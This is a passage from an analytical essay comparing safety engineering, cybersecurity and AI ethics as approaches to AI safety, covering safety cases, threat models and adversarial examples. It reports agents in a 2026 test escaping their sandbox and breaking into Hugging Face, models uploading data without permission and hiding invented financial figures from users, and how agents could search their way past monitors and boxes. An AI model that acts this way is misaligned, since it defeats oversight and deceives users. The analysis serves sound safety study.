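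They also study different things. Leveson studies an arrangement of people and machines in which the AI would be one component. Bostrom and the researchers who followed him mostly studied the AI itself and treated people as its makers, teachers or obstacles. This follows from Bostrom's premises, because if one machine can overpower everybody, managers and regulators hardly matter once it exists. But if takeoff is slow and no machine gets that far ahead, they matter a great deal, and an analysis that leaves them out will miss many ways things can go wrong.

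Suppose the two barriers now surround an AI agent. One blocks its access to the internet, the other monitors its actions, and one plan in 10,000 gets past both. An agent that picks a plan at random will almost certainly be stopped. But an agent that can consider 10,000 unrelated plans and recognise one that works has a 63% chance of getting out. The barriers' failure rate now depends on how hard the agent searches as well as on their quality, as it would with a deliberate attacker.

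Safety engineers already analyze common-cause failure. They would look for anything that both barriers depend on, such as a shared password, and remove it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) wouldn't require a failure rate. But these methods don't make numerical failure estimates reliable for AGI. Engineers estimate β, the share of failures that have a common cause, from the records of pumps and valves, which don't look for gaps in their safeguards as an AGI might.

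OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity test got past the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concluded that the company shouldn't rely only on sandboxing, which uses software to close a model off from other systems. OpenAI now combines sandboxing with other safeguards, including monitoring and training for aligned behaviour.

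Those layers can also share a cause of failure. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. If a model has a bad goal and that reasoning doesn't reveal it, alignment has failed and monitoring may fail too. OpenAI tests for this, and also sets teams of its strongest models to break out of its sandboxes. This is a sensible way to find shared causes of failure early, provided the models really try.

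### Accident records and arguments about unbuilt machines

Safety engineers learn a lot from disasters. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. It then set up SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it surface in an emergency. The Navy has since lost only one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which the programme had not certified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper about the lessons AI developers have yet to learn from disasters, cites Leveson's study of SUBSAFE.

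If Bostrom was right, the first failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) collected reports of AI failures and predicted that they would become more frequent and more serious. They rated failures of narrow AI about as serious as cybersecurity failures but thought general AI was fundamentally different.

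Bostrom and MIRI therefore relied on arguments about machines that nobody had built, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that such work doesn't recognisably use engineering methods. MIRI (2014) defended starting early by pointing out that security researchers had successfully studied covert channels, hidden ways for programs to pass information, decades before anyone saw one used in the wild. It also argued that analysts who considered only ordinary software faults would miss some hazards of AGI, such as a program that deceives its inspectors. The covert channels example shows that this kind of work can succeed, but one example gives little indication of how often it does.

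Engineers also have to reason about accidents that haven't happened. A large American study used fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor meltdowns in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. But those estimates could start from failures of pumps and valves in real plants. In 2014 nobody could measure how often an AGI would deceive its inspectors, so a fault tree would have had to start from guesses.

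By 2026 there were real failures to study. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes reports that OpenAI published on 16 September. One model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Another left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI promised to publish such reports more systematically, including cases that did no harm, much as aviation has long collected reports of near misses.

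OpenAI said the six reports didn't show how often its models behave this way, so no one can use them to estimate failure rates for a fault tree. OpenAI also decides what to publish, whereas American pilots can send their reports to NASA, which is neither their employer nor the regulator that could punish them. Dobbe warns that people won't use a reporting system if they expect no follow-up or fear that someone will use the information against them.

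### Attempts to join the two traditions

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a field called "AI Safety Engineering" but took little from safety engineering except the name. Their paper has no fault trees or hazard analysis. Its "grand challenge" was to design a safety mechanism that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times without human help. They thought a superintelligence could probably outwit any barrier, so it had to want to cooperate. Ideally, each version would provide a proof that it and its next upgrade were safe.

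They did discuss boxing as a stopgap. People would ask the machine only questions with a fixed set of answers that they could check without its help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and ask which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years. A one-word answer also leaves little room for a hidden message. Boxing is closer to ordinary engineering because it limits the damage when something goes wrong.

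Proof is a much stricter standard than engineers usually set, but it wouldn't solve the problem Leveson found most often, which was wrong specifications. A program can provably meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. MIRI partly conceded this in 2014, writing that proofs about AGI would only be especially strong probabilistic evidence, since their assumptions might be false.

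*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) began with ordinary machine learning and defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when people know the odds, and uncertainty means they don't know the odds. Training usually minimises the average error on past examples, which deals only with risk. Varshney thought this was enough for picking the top story on a news site, but not for medical diagnosis or prison sentencing.

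He adapted four strategies from other kinds of engineering:

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard, as when the builder of an airship doesn't fill it with hydrogen. In machine learning, this could mean using models simple enough for people to spot and remove misleading patterns.
- Safety reserves allow for conditions worse than expected, as in a bridge that can carry several times its normal load.
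- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, like a fuse. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- Procedural safeguards include training, warnings and audits, which are easier if developers publish their code and data.

The second strategy can change which model a hospital should buy. Suppose model A misdiagnoses 2% of patients from one population and 20% from another, while model B misdiagnoses 5% and 6%. If nine tenths of the test patients come from the first population, A's average error is 3.8% and B's is 5.1%, so A looks better. But the hospital may not know which population its patients will resemble. A makes about 3.3 times as many mistakes as B on the second population, while B makes 2.5 times as many as A on the first, so B is the better choice under a rule that minimises the worst such ratio.

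*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) sets out the same four strategies. It warns that explaining a complex model afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses. Safe fail would also be harder to achieve with the kind of agent Bostrom imagined, because such an agent, unlike a fuse, might resist being shut down.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined real accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They objected that researchers had sorted safety problems by where a design goes wrong, without checking that list against systems in use. In one case, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had failed to identify her, the safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely checked on their drivers, although they were able to.

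Raji and Dobbe wrote that investigators had declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. Dobbe later gave a more careful account, in which the investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight and safety culture as contributing factors.

Raji and Dobbe's other driving case is the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016. The driver could have overridden the car at any time, which they compare to Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptible agents. But he had come to rely on the automation and did nothing.

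These cases are good evidence that an algorithm can't be made safe without considering the people around it. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because both cars crashed after failing to recognise something in front of them. Raji and Dobbe also wanted researchers to validate safety problems against real cases, but Bostrom would have thought that waiting for real cases of the problem he cared about most would be too late.

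Dobbe then applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and that managers can watch for this. Another is that improving one component may not make the whole system safer. For example, engineers might remove the bias from a program that predicts crime. If the police still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next program.

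Hazard analysis can also start from the people who might be harmed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly through a system that sorted people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that if the designers had considered what a false accusation would do to a family, they could have set constraints to prevent that harm, including a proper way to appeal.

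For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Shalaleh Rismani and her co-authors interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks, and asked whether two safety engineering methods, FMEA and STPA, would work for them. They concluded that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. The interviews captured only first reactions, so they can't show whether either method would have prevented any harm.

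Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety research naturally extends older work on technological safety. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. However, "robust" was one of their search terms, so they were bound to find many such papers, and they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the debate about superintelligence took place. Their review still shows that much AI safety research has little to do with Bostrom.

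### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill many people. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator. Operators have to explain why their own platforms are safe, not just show that they followed a list of rules.

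A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three other researchers described four kinds of argument a developer could make about an advanced AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't cause one even if it could, or, for very powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as systems become more capable. The argument that a system wouldn't cause harm even if it could requires solving much of the alignment problem, including the treacherous turn.

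Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee careful thinking. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that a plane that had flown for 30 years must be safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its models had behaved well for years.

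In its November 2026 post, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. By contrast, a British offshore operator needs a public regulator to accept its safety case.

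### What engineers still find missing

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) replies to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that experts wrote for governments. The paper welcomes the report's mention of system safety approaches but argues that the prevailing idea of safety is still too narrow, and again recommends Leveson's work. Engineers in her tradition also ask who can stop a project when a safeguard weakens, and whether the people it may harm have any say in its design.

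The hardest question for safety engineers is what the system is for. Dobbe called large language models unsafe by design, partly because they are so flexible that developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for them. MIRI had already written in 2014 that people would want to use an AGI in more and more settings, which would make it hard to specify requirements or build valid tests. MIRI responded by studying the mathematics of agents in general, while Dobbe suggested that a hazard analysis might show that some jobs shouldn't go to AI at all.

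A safety case covers a particular use, so evidence that a model is safe for summarising reports doesn't show that it is safe for running a company's servers. An engineer would probably ask for a new or at least revised case for each important use. That would be expensive for a company that markets its model mainly as able to do almost anything.

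## How the approach differed from cybersecurity

Security researchers study what changes when somebody wants a system to fail. A saboteur, unlike a corroded valve, can wait for the moment when failure will do the most damage. Security researchers are therefore closer than safety engineers to Bostrom's worry about a machine that works against its makers.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one in four billion messages damaged by random noise. But an attacker can replace the message and calculate the right checksum for the new one, so the receiver will always accept it. To prevent this, the sender and receiver have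 to use a secret key in the calculation.

### Assets, attackers and threat models

A security analysis needs an asset to protect, an adversary who wants to harm or steal it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read X-rays. The assets include patient records and the system itself, the adversary might be a gang that wants a ransom, and the vulnerability might be a doctor's stolen password.

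A threat model is a description of who might attack, with what means and for what purpose. Defenders also use it to decide which attacks they won't defend against. A hospital, for example, may plan for criminals with stolen passwords but decide it can't afford to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Security researchers usually have three aims. In a hospital's computer system, confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the records, integrity means that nobody can tamper with the records or diagnoses, and availability means that doctors can use the system when they need it. All three aims apply to AI. For example, researchers have recovered large chunks of confidential training data from chatbots already on the market, according to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

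Qi and colleagues also explain why security researchers distrust failure rates. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker can trigger it. Defenders therefore plan for the worst case and earn trust by letting others attack their systems. One successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence. The developers then release a patch, which not every user installs, and the attackers try again. A system that has survived years of this, even if nobody has proved it secure, deserves some confidence.

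### An attacker with no stated limits

In a threat model for Bostrom's superintelligence, the asset is humanity's future and the adversary is the system itself. The closest ordinary case is a dishonest employee whom a company has to trust with some of its secrets. But the company knows roughly what a person can do and can call the police, while the developers of a superintelligence could not count on either advantage.

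Bostrom put no upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. This makes a threat model hard to use, because every defence fails against an attacker that can do anything, which leaves nothing to analyse. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that an attacker in a useful threat model should have meaningful restrictions but still be able to do damage.

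Some alignment researchers accepted this. According to a passage quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong post, security against a superintelligence is unobtainable, and people who somehow had it would struggle to know that they did. The passage says "the winning move is not to play", meaning that people should never build a machine they would have to outwit. It also says that this rule has no strong analogue in computer security. AI developers have some choice about what they build, whereas a bank can't choose to have no thieves.

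This is a good reason to work on a machine's goals instead of on stronger boxes. It also makes the view hard to test, because whenever a box works, the view's defenders can say the machine inside wasn't yet clever enough to escape.

Patching works only if someone survives the first successful attack and can still change the system. Bostrom doubted that anyone could do this with a superintelligence. Researchers in AI control, the field that took up Christiano's old term in 2023, use a more ordinary threat model, in which a particular AI with limited abilities tries to get around its safeguards.

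### What Yudkowsky took from Schneier

Security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) described how people in his field think in a short essay, *The Security Mindset*. He and a friend had opened a toy ant farm and found no ants, only a card for telling the company where to send them. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. He thought engineers ask how to make things work, whereas security people ask how to make them fail.

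A reader objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure too. They do, for example when they draw fault trees, but a fault tree usually covers failures that nobody planned.

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by MIRI in November 2017, is a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. It splits Schneier's idea of the security mindset into two skills, a distinction Yudkowsky acknowledged was his own. The first, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The second, deeper skill is looking for mistakes in your own reasons for thinking the system is safe.

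Coral's example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone might read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He could encrypt that key too, and so on until he had hidden seven keys. But someone who can read the disk directly will probably get them all, which safety engineers would recognise as a common-cause failure.

A better method is to store only a hash of each password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. A thief who reads the file still can't log in by typing what he finds there, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

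Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AGI. He once discussed how to measure a growing system's rate of improvement, so that it wouldn't do too much unsupervised thinking if it had a breakthrough overnight. When the other person said such fast improvement was unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that developers shouldn't have to guess. He said they should make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. He also argued that an operator should have to approve each new ability before the system uses it, because an operator who has to forbid abilities might be too slow.

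An automatic stop is better than his 2001 advice to plan for a takeoff lasting hours, because it doesn't depend on a particular forecast. Someone who expects progress to take decades can still agree to it. But the stop only works if the system can't fool the measurement and has no reason to disable the stop, which leads back to the shutdown problem.

Yudkowsky also borrowed the idea of a harmless failure from CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a Princeton blog post that builds on Schneier's essay. Companies used to send customers emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which contained bank statements. It would have been safer for the companies to make sure that no replies went to an address they didn't control than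 to try to work out which replies were dangerous.

The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), came out the next day. Amber has invested in drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries, and the man in charge plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral tells her that nobody can add security to a finished system the way they would add a lock to a door, because an attacker can exploit any part of the system. For a new kind of system, she expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less, and the first attempt to fail anyway.

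Those figures are a character's guesses. If they are even roughly right for AGI, a careful developer will lose a race to an equally able but careless one, as Bostrom also feared.

A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* with inside experience of fraud prevention thought companies were less strict than Coral, the security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue. In this account, companies lose some money to fraud every year and decide that the extra measures security experts want aren't worth the cost. That may be sensible when a company can afford the losses. Yudkowsky's stricter standard makes sense only for failures that nobody can recover from, so whether it suits AGI depends on how much damage an AGI could do.

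### Does the analogy need an attacker?

Coral tells Amber that the adversary matters less than the optimisation, meaning any process that selects for particular outcomes. She imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input does so is

10^100 / 10^2,400 = 1 / 10^2,300

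Testing the program on a billion random inputs a second would not reveal a failure before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program might find an input that causes one in an afternoon. A process without malicious intent might too, if it kept whatever brought it closer to such an input.

Training a neural network can find loopholes in an objective much as an attacker finds them in software, even though nobody is attacking. When a cleaning robot earns points for seeing no mess, training will favour switching off its camera if that scores well. Developers should expect training to find loopholes that they would never find by trying things at random.

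But a burglar can use any open window, whereas training reinforces exploiting a flaw only if doing so raises the score. If the office's computer network is badly protected but breaking into it doesn't help the robot see less mess, the robot has no incentive to learn how.

Unlike a human attacker, the training process also doesn't plan a way around a fix when developers correct the objective. Only a machine that already has its own goal, and understands that people stand in its way, would behave like an attacker. Critics therefore argue that the analogy assumes its conclusion, that training will produce such a machine. Security experience can help developers prepare for a hostile machine, but it can't show them how likely training is to produce one. To show that, Yudkowsky needs the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and some account of what training does.

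Coral doubts that anyone can fully put the deeper skill into words, and she calls her own advice on learning it a wild guess. A security professional finds out how good she is when somebody breaks her system. In 2017 alignment researchers had no AGI to attack, so they had no comparable way to tell people with the skill from people who were just very worried.

### Adversarial examples and their rules

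By then, machine learning researchers had found that their own systems could be attacked. In 2013 a team that included Sutskever showed that tiny changes to a photograph, usually invisible to a person, could make a neural network mislabel it. Such a photograph is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model go wrong. Dozens of papers soon proposed defences, and many presented them as security research.

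Gilmer and colleagues doubted that these papers had much to do with security. Most of the papers assumed that an attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only by a small amount, measured across the pixels. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could see, but found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for instance, has to fool the software that looks for copyrighted video, but he can crop the picture because his viewers won't mind.

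Defence papers often gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make driverless cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

Some defences even made attacks easier. An attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and many defences increased the number of ordinary images that models got wrong. Suppose an undefended model misreads 1% of ordinary images and 90% of altered ones, while a defended model misreads 5% and 50%. If a share p of all images come from an attacker who follows the rules, the two models make equally many mistakes when

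0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.90 × p = 0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p

This gives p = 1/11, or about 9%, so the defence is worth having only if attacks are more common than that. For one published defence, Gilmer and colleagues put the threshold at 7.1%.

They then tested the best-defended model for recognising handwritten digits against an attacker who didn't follow the rules. They left each digit readable and changed only the background, and the model got every image wrong. In another test they drew a line across the image at random, and it typically took six tries to find a line that fooled the model.

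Other researchers had already shown that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors claimed. The habit of attacking one another's work had exposed bad defences but produced few good ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to introduce the small-change rules and had meant them as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. Researchers got better at the toy problem, but their solutions didn't seem to carry over.

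This literature made the mistake of restricting the attacker in ways that no real attacker would accept, while Bostrom's made the opposite mistake of hardly restricting the attacker at all. Gilmer and colleagues recommended starting with an actual system and the people who attack it, which alignment researchers couldn't yet do.

### The malicious use report

The other early work to connect AI safety with cybersecurity was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It covered ways that criminals, governments and others might deliberately use AI to do harm over the next five years or so, such as automated hacking, armed drones and faked videos.

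Its 26 authors came from FHI, CSER, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the security company Endgame, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and a defence think tank. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set deliberate misuse aside to concentrate on accidents.

Alignment doesn't prevent misuse and can make it worse. By Christiano's definition, a system that tries its best to help a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. If its makers want it to refuse, they have to make it consider other people's interests too, and then keep users from talking it out of doing so.

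### Separating safety from security

Companies had to do this with language models, in products that millions of people used. Users soon discovered jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Critics replied that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb were too simplistic to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues thought this missed the security researchers' point, which was that a safeguard people can break has failed even if the current model can't reveal anything very harmful, because the next model might.

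They also argued that safety training can work well against accidents but badly against attackers, so developers should measure its performance against each separately. They searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of the five in a discussion of AI security.

The words "safety" and "security" cause trouble in diplomacy too. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both. If American negotiators propose an agreement on "AI safety" and mean it to cover attacks, their counterparts may expect something narrower, as in past talks on nuclear weapons, where safety meant preventing accidents and security meant keeping out thieves and saboteurs.

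Qi and colleagues distinguished safety from security mainly by what needs protection. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Lin and colleagues distinguished them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. *SoK* (2024), a survey of models that handle images and sound as well as text, found the two harder to separate. It argued that an attacker who manipulates a model into misbehaving is exploiting a failure of the model's own safety mechanisms.

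The misaligned superintelligence Bostrom described could be classed as a safety problem or a security problem. Lin and colleagues class it as safety, because no person intends the harm. But defenders would have to plan for an intelligent opponent, and the methods for doing that come mostly from security.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek, the institute also set up a team with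 the Home Office to work on criminal misuse.

The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in Fortune (2025) that it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work wouldn't change. But in 2023 its stated goal had been to explore all the risks, including social harms, so at least its official description had narrowed.

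Most critics objected to what the institute had dropped. In LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, regretted that the government had explicitly excluded bias. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). The AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the government was turning towards military uses of AI models that are vulnerable to cyberattack.

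The Center for Data Innovation made the opposite complaint in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), arguing that the institute still focused too much on a narrow set of risks and should have helped people put AI to use.

Several people noticed the timing of the renaming. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, pointed out that US vice president JD Vance had just criticised AI safety efforts at a summit in Paris. His criticism may have influenced the choice of the new name, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

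Bostrom's problem remained part of the institute's work after the name changed. In a statement to the Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle said that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Bias had no equivalent place in the new remit.

### When a laboratory's own agents break in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got past the limits on their internet access, doesn't fit neatly under either word.

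The incident was in one respect an ordinary security failure, because OpenAI had relied on a barrier that didn't hold. Afterwards, it decided not to rely on that kind of barrier alone.

The break-in also resembles part of Bostrom's argument, because the intruder was the system being tested rather than an outside criminal. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent pursuing a high score has a reason to look for anything that might help, wherever it is. But the break-in alone doesn't show why the system did it. Companies may be training models to behave this way by rewarding high scores, in which case the break-in would be weak evidence about intelligent agents in general.

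The rest of Bostrom's scenario did not occur. The agents had no decisive lead, and OpenAI could still change its safeguards afterwards. The agents also did not wait until nobody could stop them, which a machine planning a treacherous turn would do.

The definitions from 2024 and 2025 don't clearly classify a break-in of this kind. By Qi and colleagues' test, it is a safety failure for the agents' maker and a security failure for the victim. Lin and colleagues' test depends on whether somebody intended the attack, and only the agents could have intended it.

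## The dispute over long-term and present harms

Britain's AI Security Institute announced that it would not focus on bias, which left that subject to the neighbouring field of AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, mostly in systems already in use. Many people in the field think that Bostrom's followers have drawn attention and money away from those harms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, was surprised to learn that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms.

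### Two fields with different founding cases

The two fields are about the same age. In 2014, the year of *Superintelligence*, researchers held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which led to a conference in 2018. The fairness field's founding studies examined products that people already used. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care based on their predicted costs. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help.

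The designers wanted to find sick people but trained the algorithm to predict cost, much as the designers of the imaginary cleaning robot wanted a clean office but rewarded it for seeing no mess. An alignment researcher would recognise this mistake and look for a better objective. An AI ethics researcher would also ask why Black patients got less care in the first place, who chose cost as the target, and how a patient could appeal. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice.

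Ethics researchers audit systems in use, interview the people affected, and borrow from law and sociology. Safety researchers started with thought experiments and theorems and later ran experiments on models. Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruist donors, while Gebru's research institute started in 2021 with grants from older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur.

Engineers sometimes complain, correctly in some cases, that work in AI ethics calls for justice or inclusion without specifying what to change in a model. The hospital study did specify a change, which was to stop using cost alone as a stand-in for illness.

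### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A second letter compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many complaints followed. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

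This argument is about priorities, so whether superintelligence is a real threat doesn't settle it. It depends on whether worry about extinction takes attention from present harms, and Häggström points out that the effect could go either way. Suppose the public spends 100 hours on the harms of AI, 60 of them on ethics and 40 on extinction. If extinction now takes 70 hours and the total stays the same, ethics is left with 30. But if frightening headlines get more people interested in AI and the total rises to 150, ethics gets 80 even though extinction still takes 70.

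Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best test so far in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed 10,800 participants across three online experiments news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential risks, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce that worry.

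Two earlier studies, which Häggström calls preliminary, support the same conclusion. In one, people who had first read about AI safety supported action on AI ethics more strongly. In the other, attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the months after the open letters, though the spread of ChatGPT over the same period may have been the reason.

The simplest version of the argument, that scaring people about extinction makes them care less about bias, looks wrong. But a survey can't show how a minister with a crowded agenda or a foundation with a fixed budget sets priorities. Britain's institute did drop bias as a focus, although it gave priority to crime and national security rather than to extinction.

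Conference papers give some idea of how researchers spend their time. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro counted papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 a year to 1,213, and kept a fairly steady share of 5% to 7%. The critics can point to the seven general conferences, where most researchers publish and where the share for ethics fell to 4.2%, but this is only weak evidence that safety work crowded out ethics work.

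Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but he found that nearly all such demands came from AI ethics. He is mainly a safety researcher himself. The imbalance may exist simply because people whose field is gaining money and attention have less to complain about.

### Whether the case rests on unstated assumptions

The AI ethics researcher Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, it deserves no attention. Because she disputes whether the risk is real, defenders of work on it can't answer her by showing that there is enough attention for both long-term and present harms.

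Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind the story. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk, with at least two of them reading each paper. They had three main complaints:

- Many papers define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and take it for granted that machines will acquire these.
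- Many give dates or probabilities for events that have never happened. One concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The reviewers think such numbers make speculation look like measurement.
- Almost none discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the companies that own the data centres. AI simply gets better.

The complaint about consciousness doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, because his definition of intelligence doesn't include consciousness. A paper's argument is weaker than his if it depends on the machine being sentient.

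The complaint about numbers is fair when an author can't say where they came from. But leaving them out doesn't remove the problem, because a government that ignores the risk is still behaving as if its probability were low.

The third complaint is the most serious, because a fast takeoff needs hardware, money and electricity. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose paper was one of the few exceptions in the review, argued that hardware was improving more slowly and that each new discovery was taking more research. In terms of Bostrom's formula, he expected recalcitrance to rise. If he is right, an intelligence explosion is much less likely, but a slow loss of control is still possible.

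Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones that policymakers must put first. Their review doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows that many authors didn't defend their assumptions, not that the assumptions are false. It also left out books and blogs, where people had made most of the case for taking these futures seriously, so the 81 works it covered didn't include *Superintelligence*. The reviewers acknowledge that their databases didn't cover every view in the field.

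They also misrepresent some people's views. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen and US vice president JD Vance with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen thinks the main danger is that regulation will slow AI down, and Vance is a critic of AI safety efforts.

### What the origins of an idea can show

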